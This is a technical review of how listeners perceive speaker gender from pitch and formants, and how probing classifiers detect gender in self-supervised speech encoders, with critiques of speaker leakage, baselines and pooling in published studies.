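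Pernet and Belin's stronger claim, that listeners ignore pitch when timbre is clear, has less support. It comes from a mathematical model of how the two cues combine. The model's predictions differed from the data near both ends of the series, where the voices are clearly male or clearly female and the claim should apply.

### Why changing one cue often fails

Longer speech gives listeners more information about a speaker's gender. *Resynthesis of Transmasculine Voices to Assess Gender Perception* (Groll, Dahl and colleagues, 2022) reviews two studies in which listeners usually judged gender by F0 when the F0 and formants of a single vowel conflicted. But in another study it cites, women speaking whole sentences still sounded female after the experimenters lowered their F0 into the male range.

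Hillenbrand and Clark (2009) shifted F0, the formants or both in men's and women's sentences towards values typical of the other sex. Shifting both changed the perceived sex about 82% of the time, while shifting only one usually did not. Barreda and Assmann (2021), in *Perception of gender in children's voices*, note that the shifts worked more often on isolated syllables than on sentences. A sentence also has melody, rhythm and "s" sounds, and the shifts leave much of this intact.

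This result is consistent with Skuk and Schweinberger's, although F0 alone was effective in their experiment. They had made every other property androgynous, so no other cue conflicted with the pitch. In Hillenbrand and Clark's sentences, everything except the shifted cue still indicated the original sex. The effect of a cue therefore depends on what the other cues indicate.

The practical rule is to change pitch and formants together and test the result on whole sentences. The two cues carry much of the same information, so listeners can often manage without one of them. If someone raises only the pitch of a man's voice, by the nine semitones that usually separate the sexes, many listeners will probably hear a man with a high voice or be unsure. Even changing both cues failed to change the perceived sex in about one sentence in five.

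The choice of vowel also matters. *Gender Perception After Raising Vowel Fundamental and Formant Frequencies* reports that raising the formants made all four test vowels sound more feminine than raising F0 alone, but the size of the effect varied by vowel. The voice was convincingly "not male" for vowels with a high F1. Hope and Lilley (2021), in *Gender expansive listeners utilize a non-binary, multidimensional conception of gender*, argue that that study's fixed pitch of 175 Hz may have encouraged a "not male" judgment, because earlier studies put the upper limit of the neutral range at 156 to 165 Hz. They also object that Coleman's 85 Hz is far below the neutral range.

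### How much of the judgement pitch explains

*Voice, Articulation, and Prosody Contribute to Listener Perceptions of Speaker Gender* (Leung, Oates and Chan, 2018) reviewed 38 articles and pooled their results where the data allowed. Average F0 accounted for 41.6% of the variance in listeners' judgements of gender, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64.

Some of the 41.6% may be due to the formants, because they tend to rise and fall with pitch from one speaker to the next. The formants account for only part of the other 58.4%, which also includes disagreement between listeners and measurement error. The figure does not mean that pitch determines 41.6% of judgements, or that people who hear only pitch would be right 41.6% of the time.

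The share also depends on which speakers a study includes. If the other influences on ratings are unrelated to pitch, the share that pitch explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2 s^2}{b^2 s^2 + e^2}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of pitch among the speakers, *b* is the change in rating for each unit of pitch, and *e*² is the variance from everything else. Suppose *b* and *e* are both 1. A group of men and women with a pitch spread of 2 gives a share of 4/5, or 80%. A group with half that spread gives 1/2, or 50%, although the listeners judge voices in exactly the same way. A figure pooled from different groups of speakers is therefore a poor guide to how much a given change in pitch will alter a judgement.

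Leung and colleagues also found that resonance, loudness, articulation and intonation were associated with perceived gender. Tempo was not associated with it, even though men tend to speak faster, so listeners may not use every difference between men's and women's speech. The evidence on breathiness was mixed. They warn of a significant risk of bias in the research they reviewed.

### Children

Pitch and formants should be of little help in judging the gender of young children, because boys and girls overlap almost entirely in both. Barreda and Assmann tested this with 140 speakers aged 5 to 18, five boys and five girls at each age, who had stated their own gender. Twenty adults heard single syllables such as "heed", and another 20 heard the same syllables inside a sentence. Listeners judged gender correctly 72% of the time with syllables and 84% with sentences. For children aged five to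 eight, the estimated accuracy on syllables was modestly above chance, at 63% (uncertainty range 53% to 71%).

Listeners seemed to allow for the speaker's age. A voice with an F0 of 200 Hz is much more likely to be male if the speaker is 11 than if the speaker is 18, and a fixed boundary between male and female voices would classify nearly all young children as girls. A statistical model whose boundary moved with age predicted the listeners' answers far better than a model with a fixed one. Listeners did not need to be told the age in advance. Those who saw it on a screen identified the speaker's gender correctly 76% of the time, compared with 78% for those who did not.

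Listeners must also have used something besides average pitch and formants. They identified about two thirds of the speakers more accurately than the model predicted from pitch, formants and several measures of voice quality. By chance, this would be true of half the speakers. Barreda and Assmann suggest that listeners used learned patterns of articulation and melody, but they did not measure melody. The averages also don't show how much accuracy varied between children. Listeners identified the gender of some children under 11 almost perfectly and consistently got others wrong.

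Cartei and Reby (2013) also found signs of cues beyond pitch and formant spacing in *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices*. They took words spoken by two boys and two girls aged eight, set the pitch to a flat 260 Hz, and scaled the formants up or down in steps of 2%. As the formant spacing widened, gradually more of the 252 adult listeners heard a girl. Half of them heard a girl at a spacing of about 1,400 Hz for the boys' voices and 1,300 Hz for the girls'. At 1,350 Hz, therefore, most listeners still judged the children's gender correctly, although pitch and formant spacing were the same. The experiment used only four children, so the extra cue could be peculiar to them.

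### Transgender and gender-diverse speakers

Testosterone treatment lets researchers compare two voices of the same person. Groll and colleagues used a sentence from each of three transmasculine speakers (people assigned female at birth who identify with another gender), recorded before treatment and again after about a year. They swapped average F0, the F0 curve and the formants between the two recordings in every combination, which gave 16 versions per speaker. Twenty listeners rated the gender of each version on a continuous scale.

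Of the three features, only average F0 had a significant effect on its own. This may have more to do with what testosterone changes than with how people listen. Testosterone mainly lowers pitch, and a study that Groll and colleagues cite found that transgender men's formants after treatment were lower than those of other speakers assigned female at birth, but higher than those of cisgender men (men assigned male at birth). If treatment changed the formants only a little, exchanging them could not have had much effect. The rest of the recording, apart from F0 and formants, also mattered, so the two main cues did not account for the whole judgement, as with the children.

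Groll and colleagues also cite a finding that F0 predicts perceived gender less well for transfeminine speakers than for cisgender women. They take this as a sign that listeners may judge the two groups differently. But the same result could occur if F0 varied more within one group than within the other, as the formula above shows.

*Voice Gender Diversity* reviews 45 studies published between January 2020 and January 2025. F0 and formants remain key cues in these studies. Listeners often placed gender-diverse voices between male and female, or heard a gender that differed from the speaker's own. These findings may be biased, according to the review, because most of the work concerns transfeminine voices and many experiments treat gender as binary. When listeners can answer only "male" or "female", they cannot report that a voice sounded like neither.

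Hope and Lilley built seven synthetic voices with an average F0 of 144 Hz and different combinations of male, female and neutral vocal tracts and pitch curves. Listeners rated each voice on separate scales for masculine, feminine and "other", and could choose several labels, including "non-binary". The 19 listeners who were transgender, non-binary or both used more of each scale than the 28 cisgender listeners and systematically labelled the neutral voices non-binary.

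Groll and colleagues cite a study in which listeners' own gender identity did not affect their average ratings of a transmasculine speaker. The two results may be compatible, because an average rating on a single male-to-female scale would not show whether some listeners heard a third category.

The choice of answers also matters when testing recordings altered to hide gender. If listeners must choose between "man" and "woman" and are right half the time, every voice may sound ambiguous, or half of the voices may still sound like the original gender while the other half clearly sound like the opposite one. In the second case, half of the speakers would have no protection. Reporting the answers for each voice separately, with a confidence rating like the one Coleman used, would distinguish the two cases.

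## Training a probe to detect gender in a speech representation

A probe tests whether a speaker's gender can be predicted from an encoder's vectors. The encoder stays frozen, so training the probe takes little computation. Published probes often score above 95%, but in some studies the test speakers were also in the training data, which makes those scores hard to interpret.

### The procedure

1. Run every recording through the frozen encoder and save the frame vectors from each layer. The large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have 24 transformer layers, each of which outputs 1,024 numbers per frame.
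2. Pool the frame vectors of each recording, usually by averaging, and leave out any padding (silence that software adds to make recordings equally long). Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, padded recordings to 30 seconds and averaged over the padding too. For a 5-second clip, five sixths of the frames in such an average are padding.
3. Divide the speakers into training, validation and test groups. All recordings of one person go into the same group, along with any altered copies.
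4. Rescale each of the 1,024 numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using only the training speakers to calculate the scale.
5. Train the classifier on the training speakers.
6. Choose the layer and the training settings by the score on the validation speakers, then measure the final score once on the test speakers.
7. Measure the baselines on the same test speakers.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression, a linear probe:

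$$P(\text{woman} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the pooled vector, *w* holds one weight for each of its numbers, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The probe predicts "woman" when the probability is above one half.

Keeping training and test speakers separate is difficult when a dataset doesn't identify its speakers, as with one of the two datasets that Herron and colleagues used. They sorted the recordings of its 593 speakers into 146 groups, each containing speakers who matched on every listed attribute, such as gender, age and ethnicity. They then put each group entirely in the training set or the test set. No speaker can appear in both sets, provided that a person's attributes are the same in every recording. But this split also makes the test harder, because every test speaker has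 a combination of attributes that was absent from training.

### Baselines

The majority baseline is the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the more common label. For the 49 men and 13 women in Raj and colleagues' data, it is 79%. Because accuracy can be this high without detecting gender, many studies report macro-F1 instead. The F1 for women combines precision (the share of speakers the probe labels as women who are women) and recall (the share of women the probe labels as women). Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for men. On the same data, a classifier that labels everyone a man has an F1 of 0.88 for men and 0 for women, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

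A second baseline is a classifier whose only input is the speaker's median F0, measured with the same wide search range for all speakers. F0 alone can reach about 96% accuracy, so a probe must score higher to give evidence that the vectors carry more than pitch. A stricter check is to test the probe only on speakers whose F0 lies between about 140 and 180 Hz, where pitch is a weak cue to gender.

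Training a separate probe for pitch also helps. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes one that predicts the logarithm of F0 from voiced frames only. If unvoiced frames had been given a pitch of zero, the probe would have had to predict both whether the vocal folds vibrate and how fast.

*HPP-Voice* (2025) compares neural encoders with MFCCs, a compact summary of the shape of the spectrum that requires no trained network. It scores gender classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one gender above a random member of the other, for which chance is 0.5. MFCCs reached 0.92 and WavLM, the best encoder, reached 0.98, so most of the gender information that the WavLM classifier used was available without a neural network.

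*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews another baseline, a probe on an encoder with random weights. Such probes can do surprisingly well, because even random layers pass on much of the information in their input. Comparing them with probes on the trained encoder shows how much training contributed. This matters less for privacy, since gender that a probe can recover is exposed whether or not training contributed.

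### The x-vector result of 2019

The accuracy of close to 99% that Raj and colleagues reported for x-vectors is weaker than it looks because the majority baseline is also high. Their recordings came from RedDots, a collection of short spoken phrases. Men account for 473 of its 572 recording sessions (83%), so the baseline may be even higher by recording than by speaker. Raj and colleagues gave errors on women more weight during training, which discourages a probe from always predicting "man" but doesn't lower the baseline for accuracy.

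The split between training and test data is a bigger problem. Raj and colleagues started with 2,484 recordings and added copies with music, background speech or noise, for a total of 9,936. They trained on 90% of these and tested on the other 10%, and they don't mention keeping speakers separate. With 62 speakers, each person contributed about 160 versions, and a random split would put about 144 of them in the training set. For any test item, the chance that the training set includes at least one of the other three versions of the same recording would be 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%.

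A probe can exploit this by identifying the speaker and outputting the label it learned for them, and x-vectors are well suited to that because they are designed to identify speakers. In another of the paper's tests, a probe identified which of more than 800 sessions a recording came from with about 45% accuracy. When it was wrong, it usually chose another session by the same speaker.

The paper also compares x-vectors with i-vectors, an older kind of speaker embedding that comes from a statistical model. Probes predicted gender more accurately from i-vectors until Raj and colleagues added noisy recordings to the x-vector network's training data. The difference arose because the x-vector probe misclassified some recordings of women and the i-vector probe misclassified none. The data included only 13 women, so one or two unusual voices could have caused this.

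In other tasks, having the same speakers in the training and test data can greatly inflate scores. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, retrained seven published designs for recognising emotion in speech, first with shared speakers and then with separate ones. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. A classifier on frozen wav2vec 2.0 vectors had the smallest loss, but it still lost 25.7 points on a dataset of four speakers. They argue that copying recordings before the split, as Raj and colleagues did, makes the leak between training and test data worse.

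Testing on new speakers probably lowers accuracy much less for gender. A probe can get the answer by recognising a speaker from training, but pitch and formants also work for new speakers, so it needs this shortcut less. Bourrel and colleagues put no speaker in both the training and test sets, and their linear probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.924 to 0.941 on the speech recognition models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and OpenAI's Whisper. The test set had 779 recordings by men and 721 by women. The speaker split may not be the only reason these scores are well below 99%. The recordings came from volunteers who reported their own gender, and the averaged representations included padding.

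### Eleven encoders compared

The broadest comparison so far is *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which covers 11 models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and UniSpeech-SAT families. UniSpeech-SAT is a related design whose pretraining puts extra emphasis on speaker information. The recordings came from TextrolSpeech, a combination of several English datasets with 1,327 speakers. Chiu and colleagues averaged the frame vectors of each layer and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 500 units. They used 212,400 utterances for training, 23,603 for validation and 200 for testing. The table gives percent accuracy at the layer that did best in validation.

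| Encoder | Gender, validation | Gender, test | Speaker identity, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 99.1 | 99.5 | 84.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 99.4 | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| HuBERT Base | 98.8 | 98.5 | 76.8 |
| HuBERT Large | 99.1 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| HuBERT XLarge | 99.2 | 99.5 | 95.6 |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | 98.9 | 97.5 | 81.3 |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base-Plus | 98.9 | 100.0 | 77.9 |
| UniSpeech-SAT Large | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
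| WavLM Base | 99.0 | 99.5 | 81.8 |
| WavLM Base-Plus | 99.0 | 98.5 | 83.6 |
| WavLM Large | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.7 |

Going from Base to Large raised validation accuracy by only 0.3 or 0.4 points for gender, but by 12 to 18 points for identity. The gender test scores vary more, but the test set has only 200 utterances, so the range from 97.5% to 100% is a difference of five mistakes. UniSpeech-SAT Base-Plus has the best test score and one of the lowest validation scores, which suggests that the differences in test scores are mostly due to chance.

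Chiu and colleagues also probed pitch, tempo and energy, each divided into high, normal and low. Validation accuracy was 92% to 94% for pitch, 85% to 88% for tempo and 67% to 73% for energy. For emotion it was 92% to 96%, but the baseline is also high. About 84% of the corpus comes from datasets in which every recording is labelled "neutral", so always answering "neutral" would be right at least that often.

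They compared these models with five speaker embedding models, which scored 99.4% to 99.7% on gender but only 84% to 86% on pitch and 67% to 69% on tempo. They conclude that gender is easy to read from every layer of every model, that larger models capture basic acoustic attributes little better than smaller ones, and that general-purpose encoders preserve more about pitch and speaking style than specialised speaker embeddings do.

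The first conclusion is credible because so many models agree, but the exact percentages don't measure how well the probes would do on new speakers. Chiu and colleagues split the data by utterance, and they list this and the small test set as limitations. An identity probe needs the same speakers in training and testing because it can only identify speakers it was trained on. The gender probe didn't need this overlap, but it used the same split, which gave it the same shortcut as in the x-vector study. The paper also doesn't report a score for pitch alone.

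Gender accuracies this close to 100% don't show which encoder is better. *S-JEPA* (2026), which introduces a new self-supervised encoder, reports 99.6% on LibriSpeech for its own model and 99.5% for the runner-up, but each figure varied by about 0.3 points between random splits.

### When a probe memorises speakers

Herron and colleagues used different speakers for training and testing, and found that linear probes did far better on the training speakers than on new ones. The probes had learned the gender of individual speakers as well as general differences between men's and women's voices.

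Even a linear probe can memorise individual speakers. In a space of *d* dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points, unless the points line up in some special way. The vectors had 1,024 dimensions, and the larger dataset had 1,038 speakers, only some of whom were in the training set. If each speaker's recordings lie close together, a linear probe could therefore fit almost any assignment of labels to the training speakers, including a random one.

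To prevent this, Herron and colleagues divided the probe into two linear steps and added an opponent:

1. A projection *P* reduces the 1,024 numbers to five.
2. One classifier predicts gender from the five numbers.
3. A second classifier predicts from the same five numbers which training speaker is talking.
4. All three parts train until they stop improving. At this stage, the speaker classifier's errors have no effect on the projection.
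5. Training then continues with gradient reversal. The gradient tells the program how to change each weight to reduce an error. The program flips the sign of the speaker classifier's gradient before applying it to the projection, so the projection changes in the direction that makes speakers harder to tell apart.

In the last step, the projection is in effect minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$$

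where each $\mathcal{L}$ is a classifier's error and λ sets how much the speaker term counts. Projections to 10 and 50 numbers gave similar results.

The adversarial speaker classifier must be what stops the probe from memorising speakers, because the reduction to five numbers can't. A linear probe for two classes uses only one direction in the space, and any such direction fits through a five-number bottleneck unchanged. The bottleneck mainly limits how much speaker information is left for the adversary to remove. Keeping gender conflicts slightly with removing speaker identity, since gender helps to identify a speaker. A projection that keeps gender can therefore never reduce the speaker classifier to guessing among all speakers, and too large a λ would remove some gender information and make the probe's score too low. In practice the harm was small, since gender was still almost perfectly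 predictable. The paper doesn't report the gap between training and new speakers before or after the change, so it is hard to tell how much the remedy helped.

An easier way to detect memorising is to train a probe on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed this check for text in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from a language model's vectors. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They call the difference between real and control accuracy "selectivity". A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe did almost as well on random labels, its accuracy on the real task may owe more to memorising.

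Belinkov doubts that control tasks carry over easily from words to whole sentences, but for gender in speech, the speaker can naturally take the place of the word. The experimenter randomly gives each speaker one of two labels, trains the probe, and tests it on other recordings of the same people. A high score means that the probe can recognise individuals. On new speakers, the probe can't predict the random labels and its score must be near 50%, so an audit that trains and tests on different speakers has little need for this control. It is most useful for judging published results from probes trained and tested on the same speakers.

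### Linear, non-linear and attention probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, so it can miss gender information that lies only in the relationship between numbers. Suppose two of the numbers are always +1 or −1, equal for women and opposite for men, and each is +1 half the time in both groups. Neither number alone predicts gender. A weighted sum of the two can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which is 75% of speakers if half are women. A probe with a hidden layer could learn the rule and classify all four correctly.

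In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) erased the linear traces of gender from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT vectors. Linear probes then fell to near chance, but a non-linear probe could still detect gender, especially in the early layers. On unmodified vectors, the difference between linear and non-linear probes is usually small. Herron and colleagues added a hidden layer to their probe and found no significant improvement.

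Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that can't easily memorise, and found that cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6% while barely affecting accuracy on the real task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of control tasks and, according to Belinkov, argues that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information vectors contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly one could transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors, which accounts for both the probe's accuracy and its complexity.

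A linear probe is suitable for finding out whether gender is easy to read from a representation, or for comparing layers. Someone who claims that vectors no longer reveal gender should test the claim with the strongest probe they can train, because an attacker has no reason to prefer a simple one. A strong probe may memorise its training speakers, but this does not inflate its test accuracy as long as the test speakers are new.

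Pooling can hide gender information as much as a weak classifier can. Suppose one dimension of the first of 100 frames contains a gender signal of +1 or −1, and the same dimension in the other 99 frames holds random values with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the frames shrinks the signal to ±0.01, while the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the signal is practically lost. Probing a single frame avoids this only if the experimenter happens to choose the right one.

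Fucci and colleagues therefore let the probe learn which frames to use. Their attention probe has a single query, a list of learned numbers that it compares with every frame to decide how much that frame should count. They describe the probe with two large weight matrices, but with one query and no non-linear step after the averaging, it simplifies to

$$a_l = \frac{e^{u \cdot x_l}}{\sum_m e^{u \cdot x_m}}, \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot \sum_l a_l x_l + b$$

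where *x_l* is the vector of frame *l*, *a_l* is that frame's share of the average, and *u* and *w* are learned vectors. When *u* is zero, every frame counts equally and the result is an ordinary linear probe on the mean. The attention probe is therefore only slightly more complex than a linear one. It can find gender in a few frames, but it can still miss gender that lies only in combinations of numbers or in the order of the frames.

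Fucci and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on pooling because they applied four methods to the same vectors, taken from the speech encoders of three translation systems: SeamlessM4T, ZeroSwot and an older encoder-decoder model. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Method | SeamlessM4T | ZeroSwot | Encoder-decoder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value of each number over time | 61.4 | 54.5 | 65.5 | 60.4 |
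| Best of five single positions | 71.5 | 65.0 | 83.4 | 73.3 |
| Mean over time | 62.2 | 76.4 | 90.1 | 76.2 |
| Attention with one query | 75.5 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 85.8 |

The best single position was always the first, which helps explain why the mean did badly on SeamlessM4T. Some of the attention probe's lead may come from better training. Fucci and colleagues adjusted its learning rate and stopped its training according to validation results, but used a software library's default settings for the other probes. The test set had 3,702 segments but only 38 speakers, so a few difficult voices could shift any of these scores by several points. Even so, the attention probe's 13-point lead over the mean on both SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot is too large to dismiss.

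### Limits of a probe's score

A high probe score shows that gender can be read from the vectors, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property never varied in the models' training data, so it could not help with the task, yet probes still learned to predict it from the models' vectors. In speech, Bourrel and colleagues changed the vectors of men's recordings inside wav2vec 2.0 until a probe at the next layer classified 99.87% of them as female, up from 8.09%, but the word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%. Fucci and colleagues found that probe scores and the accuracy of gendered translations rise together, but a correlation across a few systems can't show that one causes the other.

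A high score also applies only to voices like those in the test set. In *Speech After Gender*, Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024) trained two gender classifiers on speaker embeddings and reached 99.1% and 97.0% accuracy on a standard dataset. They then tested the classifiers on three trans-feminine voice teachers, who each read the same sentences in 25 or 27 different voices. For every teacher, the predictions ranged from almost certainly female to almost certainly male. When pitch and resonance were both low, each classifier gave an average probability of 0.61 that the speaker was male. When both were high, the averages were 0.32 and 0.25. The classifiers had learned how men and women in the dataset usually sound, which a skilled speaker can change without changing gender. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024), which probed Whisper, discourages using such classifiers to predict people's gender.

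A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because it may reflect a weak probe, too few training speakers or a poor choice of pooling. On the ZeroSwot encoder, taking the largest values over time gave an F1 of 54.5, while the attention probe scored 89.6 on the same vectors. The lower score alone might have suggested that almost no gender information was present. A claim that a representation hides gender should therefore be based on the highest score from several kinds of probe.

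## Finding the layers, frames and directions that carry gender

Repeating a probe at every layer and time step of an encoder shows where gender is easiest to read. This matters to anyone who shares vectors from a single layer, or who wants to remove gender without damaging information about the words. In pretrained models, gender is readable at almost every layer and time step. Training a model to transcribe speech makes gender harder to read, mainly in the last layers, where it remains easiest to read at the start and end of a recording.

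### Pitch fades with depth, but gender need not

In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) tracked how models encode pitch over the course of training as well as across layers. They trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and saved checkpoints from step 100 to step 650,000. They trained probes on all 12 transformer layers of each checkpoint and tested the pitch probes on 6 speakers held out from a group of 20.

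One probe predicted F0 in hertz for each voiced frame. Its score was *R*², the share of the variation in F0 that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The first transformer layer gave the best score at every stage of training, ending at 0.89 for HuBERT and 0.92 for wav2vec 2.0. The score fell in the middle layers, to between 0.68 and 0.77 in wav2vec 2.0 and to a low of about 0.69 in HuBERT.

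Another probe predicted whether a frame was above or below the speaker's own median pitch. On this scale, a man at 140 Hz and a woman at 230 Hz can both count as high. This probe did best in the middle layers, at layer 5 of wav2vec 2.0 and layer 7 of HuBERT. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the middle layers re-encode pitch in a more abstract form, closer to a position in the speaker's own range than to a value in hertz. The loss of absolute pitch is clear, but the evidence that relative pitch replaces it is weaker, because F1 for relative pitch varied only between about 0.80 and 0.86 across all 12 layers.

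They did not probe for gender, and a lower *R*² for pitch doesn't mean that gender has faded too. Suppose half the frames come from men, averaging 120 Hz, and half from women, averaging 200 Hz, with a standard deviation of 30 Hz within each group. A probe that detects only gender, and predicts the average for that gender, is already 40 Hz closer to the mark than the overall mean of 160 Hz, and its score is

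$$R^2 = \frac{40^2}{40^2 + 30^2} = 0.64$$

A middle layer with a score of 0.69 could therefore have lost most of the finer detail of pitch and still separate men from women perfectly.

Chiu and colleagues' comparison of 11 pretrained models fits this. In every model, pitch was easiest to read from one of the first few layers, while gender stayed highly readable throughout. The best layer for gender was between 3 and 7 in ten of the models and 19 in the large wav2vec 2.0, but the differences between layers were so small that this is weak evidence of where gender is concentrated. The same speakers appeared in training and testing, which may have made the layers look more alike. But Herron and colleagues, who used different speakers for training and testing, also found that pretrained models retained gender information through most of their layers. The exception was the final layers of wav2vec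 2.0.

Models lose information about the voice at different rates across their layers. In *INSIDESSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) found that pitch and speaker identity were strongest in the early layers and declined gradually in WavLM and HuBERT. In data2vec, a related model, pitch dropped sharply from about the third layer, and in wav2vec 2.0 the marked decline came near the last layer.

They also trained decoders to rebuild the sound from one layer's vectors, then tested them on another layer's vectors. Decoders trained on early layers did not work on deep ones. A gender probe may similarly fail on a layer it wasn't trained on, even if that layer still encodes gender, so an audit needs a new probe for each layer.

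### Children's speech

Young boys and girls overlap almost entirely in pitch and formants, so their recordings test whether encoders encode subtler cues. In *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested four versions of wav2vec 2.0 on recordings of British children aged 4 to 14 (PFSTAR) and American children aged 6 to 11 (CMU Kids). Gender was easiest to classify from layers 1 to 4 in every case. Accuracy at the best layer was 91% to 95% on PFSTAR and 94% to 97% on CMU Kids. With MFCCs, a summary of the spectrum that needs no trained encoder, the same classifier reached 88% on both.

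These scores are surprisingly high, given that the adults in Barreda and Assmann's experiment judged children's gender from sentences with only 84% accuracy, even though the speakers included teenagers up to 18. The encoders may pick up cues that people miss, but the classifier may also have recognised individual children. CMU Kids has 5,180 recordings from only 76 speakers, and Sinha and colleagues do not say whether they made their 70/30 split by speaker. The PFSTAR test set has only 129 recordings, so the gap between 88% and 95% is about nine recordings. Sinha and colleagues report no separate validation set, which suggests that they chose the best layers by test score.

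Fine-tuning for transcription may also explain the decline after the early layers. Sinha and colleagues did no fine-tuning of their own, but all four versions had already been fine-tuned to transcribe adult speech. The profile therefore reflects both pretraining and this fine-tuning, which can remove a good deal of gender information by itself.

### What fine-tuning keeps

Herron and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing pretrained models with fine-tuned copies. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM on English speech recorded by volunteers for Common Voice, then probed them on short voice commands from other datasets. They trained some copies to transcribe speech and others to identify the speaker. They also trained two further versions to transcribe with an extra speaker classifier attached. One version used the classifier to encourage a middle layer to keep speaker identity,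 while the other used gradient reversal to discourage a late layer from keeping it.

| Training after pretraining | Gender and age in later layers | Dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Much harder to read | Largely kept |
| Speaker identification | Kept, often more readable than before | Little change |
| Transcription, encouraging speaker identity | Easier to read than after transcription alone | Little change from transcription alone |
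| Transcription, discouraging speaker identity | Harder to read than after transcription alone | Little change from transcription alone |

Herron and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning discarding information that doesn't help with the new task. Gender and age affect the sound of the voice, which helps to tell speakers apart but matters less for transcribing their words. Speakers of different dialects may use different sounds for the same letters, and non-native speakers may pause in unusual places, so information about dialect and whether a speaker is native can help a transcription model. Herron and colleagues call gender and age "phonetically variant" and dialect "semantically variant". Their explanation based on usefulness for the task is more convincing than these names, which are misleading because dialects differ largely in their phonetics.

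If transcription training preserves information that helps identify words, it should preserve the pitch patterns that distinguish them. In Mandarin, the same syllable means different things with a level tone and a falling one. De la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024) found in *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models* that training wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe made Mandarin tone and English word stress easier to read from the model's representations, especially in the last four layers. The benefit was smaller for emphasis on a word within a phrase, which doesn't change which word it is.

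This supports the explanation, but the probes may not have relied on pitch. Once a model has recognised a Mandarin word, the word implies the tone, and de la Fuente and Jurafsky think this is probably why the results improved. Their result shows that fine-tuning strengthens information tied to words, but not that the later layers keep the pitch contour that listeners hear as tone.

Speaker identification provides more direct evidence. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned MelHuBERT to identify speakers. MelHuBERT is a version of HuBERT that takes in a spectrogram instead of the raw waveform. After fine-tuning, its patterns of activity for men and women, and for high and low pitch, formed much tighter groups. Results from translation, which sometimes requires the speaker's gender, are consistent with this. Fucci and colleagues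 found gender in encoder-decoder models trained to translate, though those models differ from the others they tested in many ways besides the task.

Gender fades in the later layers even though it should help with transcription, because it affects the formants that distinguish vowels. Early layers might use information about the speaker's gender to correct for this effect, after which later layers would no longer need it, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

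French would allow a cleaner test. "Né" and "née" sound the same, so a model transcribing "je suis né(e)" must use the speaker's gender to choose the spelling, or guess. If models retain information that is useful for their training task, training on many such sentences should preserve more gender information in the last layers than training the same model on French without them.

### Gender at the edges of a recording

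Herron and colleagues averaged over time before probing, so their results don't show how gender information is distributed within a recording. Krishnan and colleagues instead took ten equally spaced frames from each LibriSpeech recording, including the first and the last, and trained a separate linear probe for each position in each layer. The training set had 251 speakers and the test set had 40 others, with gender labels that were probably assigned by ear.

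In pretrained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, probes could predict gender from almost every frame, though the information was somewhat concentrated towards the first and last frames. In the versions fine-tuned for transcription, probes scored close to chance on the middle frames of the last four layers but could still predict gender from the first and last frames. Pretrained HuBERT already showed part of this pattern, so transcription training can't be the only cause.

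Krishnan and colleagues also trained probes at one position and tested them at another. In the final layer of the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a probe trained on the first frame worked well on the last frame, and vice versa. These two frames therefore encode gender in much the same way, which should make it easier to remove gender information from both at once. In the pretrained model, probes transferred between most positions.

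Averaging over time can hide all of this. The probes on averaged vectors did about as well at layer 21 of the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 as at layer 10, although the individual frames had changed a great deal. Ten positions are also too few to locate gender precisely. In a 10-second recording, the second position is more than a second after the first, so the experiment can't show whether gender is encoded only in the first frame or across most of the first second.

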